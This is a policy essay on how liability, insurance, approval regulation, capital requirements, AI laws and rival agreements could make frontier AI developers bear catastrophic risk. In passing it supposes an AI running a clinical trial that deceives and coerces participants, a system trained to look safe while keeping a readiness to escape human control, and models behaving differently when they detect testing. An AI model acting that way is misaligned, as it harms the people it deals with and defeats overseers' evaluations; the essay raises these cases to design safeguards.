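Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He would use punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation for the victim's loss. They would apply when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused much worse.

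His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, deceives and coerces people into joining. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant a further $20 million.

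This $2 billion award is large enough only if deploying the system was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance of a near miss was 10%, the developer could expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for imposing an expected harm of $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm.

The proposal therefore depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the most a company and its insurers can pay, but with 10 they can cover one only 10 times as large. If a company and its insurers can pay $50 billion, 1,000 near misses would account for a $50 trillion disaster. Human extinction, at the previous estimate of $8,000 trillion, would require 160,000. Punitive damages could make developers take large disasters much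 more seriously, but they can't account for extinction in full.

A company might also make near misses rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it could train a system to behave well in ordinary work without changing what the system would do given a chance to escape human control. Weil accepts that this could happen but sees no strong reason to expect it.

American law would have to change before courts could award such damages. Courts now generally require proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the clinical trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. State courts could change these rules themselves, but Weil thinks legislation would be faster and would let companies know their liability before an accident.

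In 2024, Anthropic proposed a narrower form of liability to California lawmakers. A developer would share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and this contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough for a problem nobody has solved, and that a large enough catastrophe may leave no working court to hear a lawsuit.

### Should liability come first?

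Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They expect liability to be most useful while there are few rules for frontier AI, and to support regulation after that. A company that broke a safety rule would then face claims from victims as well as a government penalty. Besides the problem of payment, they worry that liability influences a company only according to how risky the company thinks its AI is. The companies that release the most may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a threat of damages won't stop a developer that is sure its model is safe.

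Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to act on it earlier. A regulator deciding how strict to make a rule must also weigh the risk against the cost, even if it never quantifies either, while a jury awarding punitive damages has at least seen how the system failed. This is a fair answer to the complaint that juries would be guessing, but it doesn't help if a catastrophe happens without a near miss first.

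Liability also only partly covers the harm that developers cause by racing each other. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases a system that causes harm. A court might hold OpenAI liable, but nobody could realistically sue Meta for making OpenAI less careful. Weil therefore accepts that open models and races may require other measures.

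### What insurance would add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy its system only if it bought a policy or showed that it had enough money to cover the risk itself. A developer seeking a policy would have to convince an insurer that its system was reasonably safe, which would help when the developer was overconfident.

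Insurance could correct the developer's choice in the table above. If the developer had to insure against the whole $200 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected payout, the comprehensive measures would cost $400 million including the premium, and the basic ones just over $2 billion. About $33 billion of insurance, on top of the company's own $5 billion, would be enough to make the comprehensive measures the cheapest choice.

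Compulsory insurance gives developers a reason to be careful only if the insurer can tell how careful they are. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, a developer would save nothing by being safer, and insurance would make it less careful by protecting its assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor the companies they cover.

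AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives two reasons why the market can't currently insure extreme AI catastrophes. Insurers have no past losses from which to set a price, and a catastrophe could cost more than any one insurer can pay. The lack of past losses is the more serious problem for deterrence, because the insurer in the example has to distinguish a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. Insurers' limited funds matter less because, as the example shows, partial cover can still change a company's choice.

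If no insurer will offer the required cover, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on all developers except those rich enough to insure themselves. Officials would also have to decide how much cover each model needs, which means estimating how much harm it could do. Compulsory insurance therefore gives up part of liability's main advantage, though officials can leave insurers to estimate how likely that harm is.

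The outlook is better for ordinary losses. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. Many policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and a small market has begun for policies that cover AI explicitly. Insurance against cyberattacks started the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

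However, some of the unstated cover may disappear. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general business policies. These exclusions could leave victims with claims against companies that can't pay. They could also increase demand for explicit AI cover, because a business that loses its old protection has a reason to buy a new policy and to learn what its AI use costs to insure.

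Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive for the people it is supposed to help. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies must insure against the same injuries, they will pass the cost on in higher prices, and people will pay twice to cover one loss. If strict liability added $15 a year to the price of an AI service and prevented $10 of harm to each user, users would be $5 worse off, apart from any extra compensation they received.

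Geistfeld's argument applies best to common injuries among a product's own customers. It is less persuasive when the victim is not a customer, because the higher price then makes customers cover a cost that their purchases impose on someone else. It is also weak for catastrophes, because few people have useful insurance against them.

### Nuclear plants and oil tankers

The United States has dealt with uninsurable risk before, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear plant operators buy insurance and capped their liability. Each site now carries $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, bringing the total cover to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to help any victims left uncompensated. In 2024,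 Congress extended the Act until the end of 2065.

Weil rejects this model for AI because a cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest accidents. He accepts that it may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would keep AI systems safe however capable they become. The formula for optimal liability supports his objection. When the optimal liability was 33, a cap of 9 let the developer accept more than three times the optimal level of risk.

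The shared pool is more promising than the cap. If five AI developers each had to pay $20 billion into a $100 billion fund after an accident at any of them, they would have a reason to inspect one another and to object when one neglected safety. They also have the expertise to do so. But a company that caused an accident would pay no more than its competitors, which would weaken its reason to be careful. The pool would therefore work best if that company were also liable for a large share itself.

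Congress took a different approach to oil after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes those responsible for a spill strictly liable for cleaning it up and for specified damages. Their liability is capped unless the spill resulted from gross negligence or from breaking a federal safety rule. A tanker may belong to a company that owns nothing else, so owners of large ships must prove in advance that they can pay up to the cap. A fund financed by a tax on oil covers some of the costs they don't pay.

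An AI law could copy the requirement that companies prove they can pay claims. Otherwise, a developer could put its riskiest work into a small subsidiary with few assets. The law could also copy the rule that a company loses its liability cap if it breaks a safety regulation, which would give even a company with capped liability a strong reason to comply. This rule would work only if there were AI safety regulations.

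The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 showed how much compensation can depend on which company causes an accident. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then capped liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs. BP waived the cap and promised $20 billion for claims, which a small drilling company couldn't have done. Tanker spills have become much less common since 1990, but the Act also required double hulls, so the decline isn't all due to liability.

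## What can safety rules, licences and capital requirements do that prices cannot?

The double-hull rule for oil tankers applies even to ships that have never spilled oil. Its main disadvantage compared with liability is that it raises the cost of every tanker, including those whose owners could have found a cheaper way to be safe. The extra cost is easiest to justify when money can't repair the damage, when the shipowner couldn't pay for it, or when nobody knows the right price. Officials can require a second hull without knowing exactly what a clean coastline is worth, as long as they are confident it is worth more than the hull costs.

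Before requiring ships to have a second hull, officials also need to know that it works. Nobody has found a comparable design feature that would make any AI model safe, so a law prescribing how developers build their systems might require the wrong thing. Officials could instead control when developers may test and release their systems.

### When developers and officials disagree about the danger

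In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue for this kind of control because developers may believe their systems are safer than officials think, and officials can't observe what a developer believes. Their model has two periods. In the first, a developer releases its system to everyone or tests it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

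To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a million people would each pay $10 a period to use a system that is either harmless or does $60 of harm to other people for each user. The regulator considers both equally likely, so it expects each user to cause $30 of harm, a net loss to society of $20. A test on 250,000 people would certainly show whether the system is harmful, while a test on 62,500 would have a 50% chance of doing so.

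The regulator estimates that the best choice is to test the system on 62,500 people, at an expected cost to society of $1.25 million. The test has a one in four chance of working and showing the system to be harmless, in which case releasing it to everyone is worth $10 million. The expected benefit is therefore $2.5 million, twice the cost. The expected cost of a test on 250,000 people would equal its expected benefit.

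The table shows how many people a developer would let use the system in the first period if the developer suffered none of the harm.

| Policy | Developer who thinks the chance of harm is 50% | Developer who thinks it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax equal to the actual harm | 62,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Advance tax of $30 a user | 62,500 | 202,500 |
| Advance tax of $46 a user | About 19,300 | 62,500 |
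| Limit of 62,500 testers | 62,500 | 62,500 |

A tax on the actual harm works if the developer and the regulator agree on the chance of harm. But a developer that thinks the chance is only 10% expects to pay $6 in tax per user and keep $4, so it releases the system to everyone at once.

Officials could avoid this by charging their own estimate of the harm, $30, in advance. Both developers would then lose $20 on each tester, but would still run a test because it might lead to a profitable release. The optimist is more confident of a profitable release, so it tests too many people. A tax of $46 would correct the optimist's choice but make the other developer test too few. To correct both choices, officials would have to charge the optimist more than the other developer, and the optimist could avoid the higher tax by pretending to be worried.

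Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval instead. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited number of people. After the test, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Both developers in the example want more customers than the limit allows, so both test on the maximum of 62,500 people, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe.

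The argument applies only to taxes that charge the same rate for every user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could work as well as approval if it took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users, but such a tax amounts to a limit on the number of users, enforced by a very large fine.

Approval also works when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer can never pay more than the $10 it earns from each user. Even if it agrees that the chance of harm is 50%, it expects to pay $5 per user and keep $5. A tax on the actual harm therefore no longer stops it from releasing the system at once, but a limit on the number of testers still does.

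### What the regulator has to know

The regulator still needs to estimate the system's value to its users, the harm it is likely to do and how much a test will reveal. It must also see the test results and be able to enforce a withdrawal.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge what is best for society by the regulator's beliefs, so their result assumes that the regulator is right. If the optimistic developer in the example is right that the chance of harm is 10%, immediate release is worth $13 million over the two periods and approval only $4.75 million. If the regulator is right, immediate release loses $15 million and approval gains $1.25 million. Approval does better whenever the true chance of harm is above about 23%, so the regulator can overestimate the danger considerably and still improve on an unregulated market. But nothing in the model implies that officials judge the danger better than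 developers do. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a charge for actual harm works well when developers know much more than officials and the two don't disagree much.

The model's assumption that harm grows with the number of users is reasonable for false information but not for accidents during development. Approval would have to come before internal tests, or even before training, to prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

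The second stage also requires a release that the developer can reverse, and nobody can withdraw a published model. The regulator would have to decide whether to approve publication before seeing how people would use the model, with evidence only from tests in which the developer kept control of it.

Some developers already choose to limit early releases. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this restricted release as the kind of testing their model predicts. Competition may discourage such limits.

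### How drug approval works

Drug approval is the best-known system of this kind. Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it must send laboratory and animal results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. The company usually begins with 20 to 100 volunteers to check safety and dosage. It then tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand. The FDA can stop the trials at any point, and the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

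This system makes companies look for dangers before they can sell anything, whereas liability can discourage them from looking.

But trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 people will die from it. If 20 million people later take the drug, it will kill about 2,000 of them.

Drug approval failed in the well-known case of the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for more than 18 months. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The FDA had required trials and examined the results before approving Vioxx, but this didn't protect people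 from a danger that became clear only later.

Carpenter (2024) discusses approval regulation for frontier AI, including models that people fear could threaten thousands of lives or humanity's survival. Unlike a drug, which has the same chemical effect whether or not anyone is watching, an AI model may behave differently in a trial if it can tell that it is being tested. Criminals will also look for dangerous uses that the testers never considered. Approval could therefore catch many ordinary faults but miss the rare ones that matter most. It would also delay useful systems, as it delays useful drugs.

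### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers must show that a new design meets detailed safety standards before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could destroy the plane should happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets this target because they know how often many of its parts fail, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

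The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to carry out checks on its behalf. They know the design well, but their employer wants them to finish quickly.

Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this arrangement can fail. Its MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, using a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know didn't learn of the change. A faulty reading contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA let the model keep flying, and a second plane crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

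Competition contributed to these failures. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model, and it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. The FAA might have required that training if Boeing had drawn its attention to MCAS. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA.

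Congress responded in 2020 by strengthening the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who do checks on its behalf, but it didn't end delegation. An AI regulator would probably need to delegate too, because developers employ many of the people who understand their models best. Outside auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but they would lose some of that independence if developers chose and paid them, as New York drivers choose and pay the garages that inspect their cars.

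### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do. Regulators require a minimum amount so that a bank can survive some bad loans and its owners have something to lose.

The international Basel rules of 1988 required a bank to have capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-adjusted assets. An ordinary business loan counted in full, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage counted at half its value and required $4. Loans to the governments of rich countries required no capital.

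In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson treat a bank's contribution to a financial crisis as an externality. If one bank runs short of capital, healthy banks can take over its customers and lending, but if all banks are short at once, lending shrinks and the rest of the economy suffers. A bank has little reason to consider how much its own shortage would add to a general one.

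Acharya and his co-authors would tax each bank according to how much capital it is likely to lack when the financial system as a whole is short of it. They estimate this partly from how far the bank's shares fall on the stock market's worst days. Regulators instead require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Both remedies depend on measuring how much each bank adds to the danger. Each AI developer's contribution can't be estimated in the same way, because AI has no equivalent of the stock market's many bad days.

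Banks can game capital requirements by holding assets that are riskier than the rules assume. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American rules required banks to hold $4 of capital against $100 of mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of top-rated securities backed by mortgages. Banks therefore had a reason to turn mortgages into securities and keep the ones with top ratings, many of which proved far riskier than their ratings implied.

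Later rules let large banks calculate some risks with their own models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks systematically underestimated the risk of their loans when they used their own models, and that the banks that would save the most capital underestimated it more.

A capital requirement could help where an AI developer can't pay for a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, the company would switch from the basic to the comprehensive safety measures if it had $38 billion of its own at stake. Unlike compulsory insurance, a capital requirement wouldn't require an insurer to judge how careful the company was.

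But a capital requirement doesn't correct a company's optimism about risk. If the same company believed that every risk was a tenth of its true size, it would again choose the basic measures, even with $38 billion to lose. Regulators would also have to decide how much capital to require for each model. If they relied on the developer's own tests, the developer would have the same reason to understate the danger as the German banks had.

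### AI laws in late 2026

AI laws have adopted little from these three systems. At the start of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the three American states with frontier AI laws required developers to obtain approval before releasing a general-purpose model, or to hold capital against the harm it might cause.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can examine a model, tell its developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger.

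This resembles the second stage of the approval process that Guerreiro and colleagues propose, except that a developer can release a model before the Commission examines it. The Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. More than 50 financial regulators have used sandboxes since Britain's began in 2015, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. But a developer can release a frontier model without first testing it in an EU sandbox.

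The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported unless regulators interpret the EU's reporting duty in light of its purpose.

California, New York and Illinois rely more on disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that their laws share a common template. California's SB 53, the first of the three, requires some frontier developers to follow a published safety framework and report serious incidents. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of its RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's template.

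Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It covers frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. They must publish a report before they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

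The main innovation in the Illinois law is an annual audit by an independent third party. California and New York don't require one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028. They should make it harder for a developer to ignore the promises in its safety framework, but the developer writes that framework itself. Under the shared template, a developer could accurately report that a model was risky and still release it, if its framework allowed this.

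The fines are also small. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For the smallest companies the law covers, those with $500 million in revenue, a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, 200 times the highest Illinois fine. Only the state can enforce the Illinois law, so it gives victims no new right to sue.

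Disclosure may still reduce harm indirectly. A published framework could help a victim prove negligence if the developer failed to follow it, and a warning from one company could make others more careful. Investors may also use these disclosures, though they care mainly about what the company could lose. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that almost a third of Anthropic's November filing for a share offering concerned risks from its models.

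### California's audits and chatbot rules

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that the governor signed in September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. SB 813 creates an optional government credential for auditors who demonstrate expertise in AI risks.

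Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This could encourage developers to pay for audits and help courts recognise careful companies, but it could also protect a company whose auditor was too lenient. The outcome will depend on how much weight judges give an audit that missed the problem.

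California's governor has also ordered officials to consider stronger measures, including auditors based inside frontier companies, a government-verified way to shut models down, and mandatory reports when a developer loses control of a model. Their recommendations are due by 16 November 2026, according to Mondaq. These measures would address development more directly than current laws do, but they are not yet required.

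The strictest of California's new rules concern children who use companion chatbots. Under SB 1119, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and document how it will reduce them. By default, children can use the chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. This law requires operators to change their products, whereas the frontier laws mainly require developers to publish information.

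Much of the harm that SB 1119 addresses falls on the people who use the chatbots, so it isn't an externality. Guerreiro and colleagues call this kind of harm an internality, meaning a cost that a product's users fail to consider. For example, if a user values a service at $10 but doesn't notice that it does her $4 of harm, she may pay $10 for something worth $6. The company can charge her as if the harm didn't exist, so it has even less reason to remove it.

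| Law | What it mainly uses | Does it make developers bear or reduce external costs? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Safety duties, reports, fines and the power to withdraw a model | It requires them to reduce serious risks, but not to compensate victims |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure, with fines for violations | Indirectly, through publicity and the company's own promises |
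| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and compulsory audits, with fines | Indirectly, with a stronger check on those promises |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registration of auditors and optional audits | Only if audits influence developers or courts |
| California SB 1119 | Safety rules for chatbots that children use | It requires operators to reduce harm, though mainly to users |

The EU's powers come closest to correcting an externality, because the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a danger to outsiders even if customers don't care about it. The American frontier laws could support lawsuits or later safety rules, but their own penalties are too small to make a developer account for the full harm it might do.

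### What could change in Washington

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order created a process for evaluating frontier models, but its text rules out treating the process as a licence, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. According to a discussion in Lawfare, the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to make such evaluations compulsory. Congress would probably have to pass a law first. The Cato Institute warns that a government with the power to approve models could use it to punish companies it disliked. A law could reduce that danger by setting clear standards and letting companies appeal to a court.

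The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has already changed. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

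This change would let Illinois keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal rules. A single weak national standard would be simpler for developers to follow, but it could remove one of the few outside checks on them. Technology companies still want a consistent national standard. At a debate on 1 December, their representative warned that conflicting state laws would be hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That concern applies less to the frontier laws, which place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

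Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would cover some of the risks that arise before release. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and President Trump might not sign it. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, wants Congress to go further and let the government stop the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. Officials would still need good enough tests to know when to use that power.

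## Could rival companies or rival states agree to slow down?

A power to stop dangerous releases would apply only within one country, and none of the laws in the previous section limits how quickly developers make their models more capable. Development would slow only if rivals agreed to slow down, or if a government imposed a slower pace and accepted that foreign developers might carry on. Whether rivals would keep such an agreement depends on what each could gain by breaking it.

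### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think an agreement is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. A promise to hold back is then worth little unless somebody can punish the side that breaks it.

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter will stay if he trusts the others to stay, but will chase a hare if he expects them to leave.

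The AI race could be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how dangerous it is. Suppose two rivals can each race to build a decisive AI system or pause. If both pause, neither gains or loses. A finished system has probability p of causing a catastrophe, in which each side loses D. Otherwise, its builder gains W and the rival loses L. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the payoffs. The table shows one side's expected payoff when W and L are both 10 and D is 90.

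| One side's choice | 5% risk, rival pauses | 5% risk, rival races | 20% risk, rival pauses | 20% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Race | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

If the risk is 5%, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 20%, each side does best by making the same choice as its rival, so the situation is a stag hunt.

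To find the boundary between the two games, consider a side whose rival pauses. It gets nothing by pausing, and it expects (1 − p)W − pD by racing. Pausing is therefore better when

p > W/(W + D)

In the example, the boundary is 10% because catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The boundary would be 1% if catastrophe were 99 times as bad, and 50% if it were only as bad as winning is good. The formula does not include L, so fear of a rival's victory is no reason to race if the rival has actually stopped.

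As in the third section's example, a side does better by racing if its rival races, because it bears the risk either way. The two companies in that example faced a 40% risk, well above their boundary of 25%, so both would have kept an agreement to stop.

### How much trust a pause needs

Two sides in a stag hunt can pause without the threat of punishment, but each has to be fairly sure that the other has stopped. With the numbers in the table, a side that thinks the risk is 20% should pause if it is more than 44% confident that its rival will. At a risk of 12% it must be 81% confident, because it gains only 2 by pausing if the rival pauses and loses 8.8 if the rival races. Fear of losing matters here because it raises the confidence required. If a rival's victory meant a loss of 50 instead of 10, a side would need to be 71% confident at a risk of 20% and 93% confident at a risk of 12%.

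Both sides also need similar estimates of the risk. If one thinks it is 5% and the other 20%, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. The most optimistic rival therefore determines whether both race, which is discouraging because informed people disagree widely about AI. Rivals may also value the outcomes differently. An ageing leader who hopes AI will extend his life might think winning is nearly as good as catastrophe is bad, which would put his boundary near 50%.

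A pause is more fragile when there are more rivals. Suppose a company needs to be 81% confident that all its rivals will pause before it does so itself. It can pause if it has only one rival and that rival is 90% likely to pause. With five such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them pause is 59%, so the company would do better to race.

The assumption that only the first system matters may make agreement look harder than it is. Suppose each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both sides race, the total risk is 36% and each side's expected payoff is −32.4, which is worse than the −26 it would get by pausing while its rival raced. With these payoffs, once the risk from each system exceeds about 11%, each side does best by pausing whatever its rival does, so they don't need an agreement. But real rivals use similar methods, so their systems might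 well fail in the same way, and a second racer would then add less risk.

### What makes companies cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. Cooperation is easier when companies trust one another and when they all gain a lot if all of them are careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful while others aren't, and gains little by being careless while others are careful. The fifth condition is that everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful. Each condition changes either a payoff in the table or a company's confidence in its rivals.

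Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, recommend that companies collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and strengthen the incentives to meet safety standards. They also want to correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma can be self-fulfilling too. If it is really a stag hunt, a developer that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race unnecessarily.

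### Competition law

American law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slowdown, even one that would benefit the public. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, opponents could describe a joint commitment to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

A safety motive may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that judges could not reopen the question.

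Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when rival companies cooperate. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced exhaust fumes, under an arrangement they had presented as joint research. The companies settled the case. AI developers that meet to discuss safety could likewise agree to do less safety work.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research project and later lose an antitrust lawsuit over it pay the actual damages instead of three times as much. This partial protection suits shared safety research better than a joint limit on the speed of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss such a limit.

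Critics say a waiver would let companies form a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the new rules would burden small developers far more than established ones. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

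The objection is persuasive when applied to audits and paperwork, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It is weaker against a speed limit that applies only at the frontier, since that would help smaller companies catch up. The more serious problem is that companies choosing their own limit might set it too high, since a cartel ignores harm to outsiders. If the government set the limit, it could take that harm into account, and companies that merely obeyed the limit would not have made an agreement with one another.

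### What AI companies have promised

Amodei's September essay called for slower gains in capability, not a halt. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the developer kept its safety promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

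Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk of SpaceX also backed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

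Karpf pointed out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may well like a rule that keeps everyone in their current places. That motive doesn't explain why OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing, agreed so quickly, though Altman had promised only to admit evaluators and had accepted no limit on speed.

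On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page text that commits the companies to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor and a committee of each company's board provide further checks. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

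The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed only to "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by then. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, but the accord provides no remedy if they haven't.

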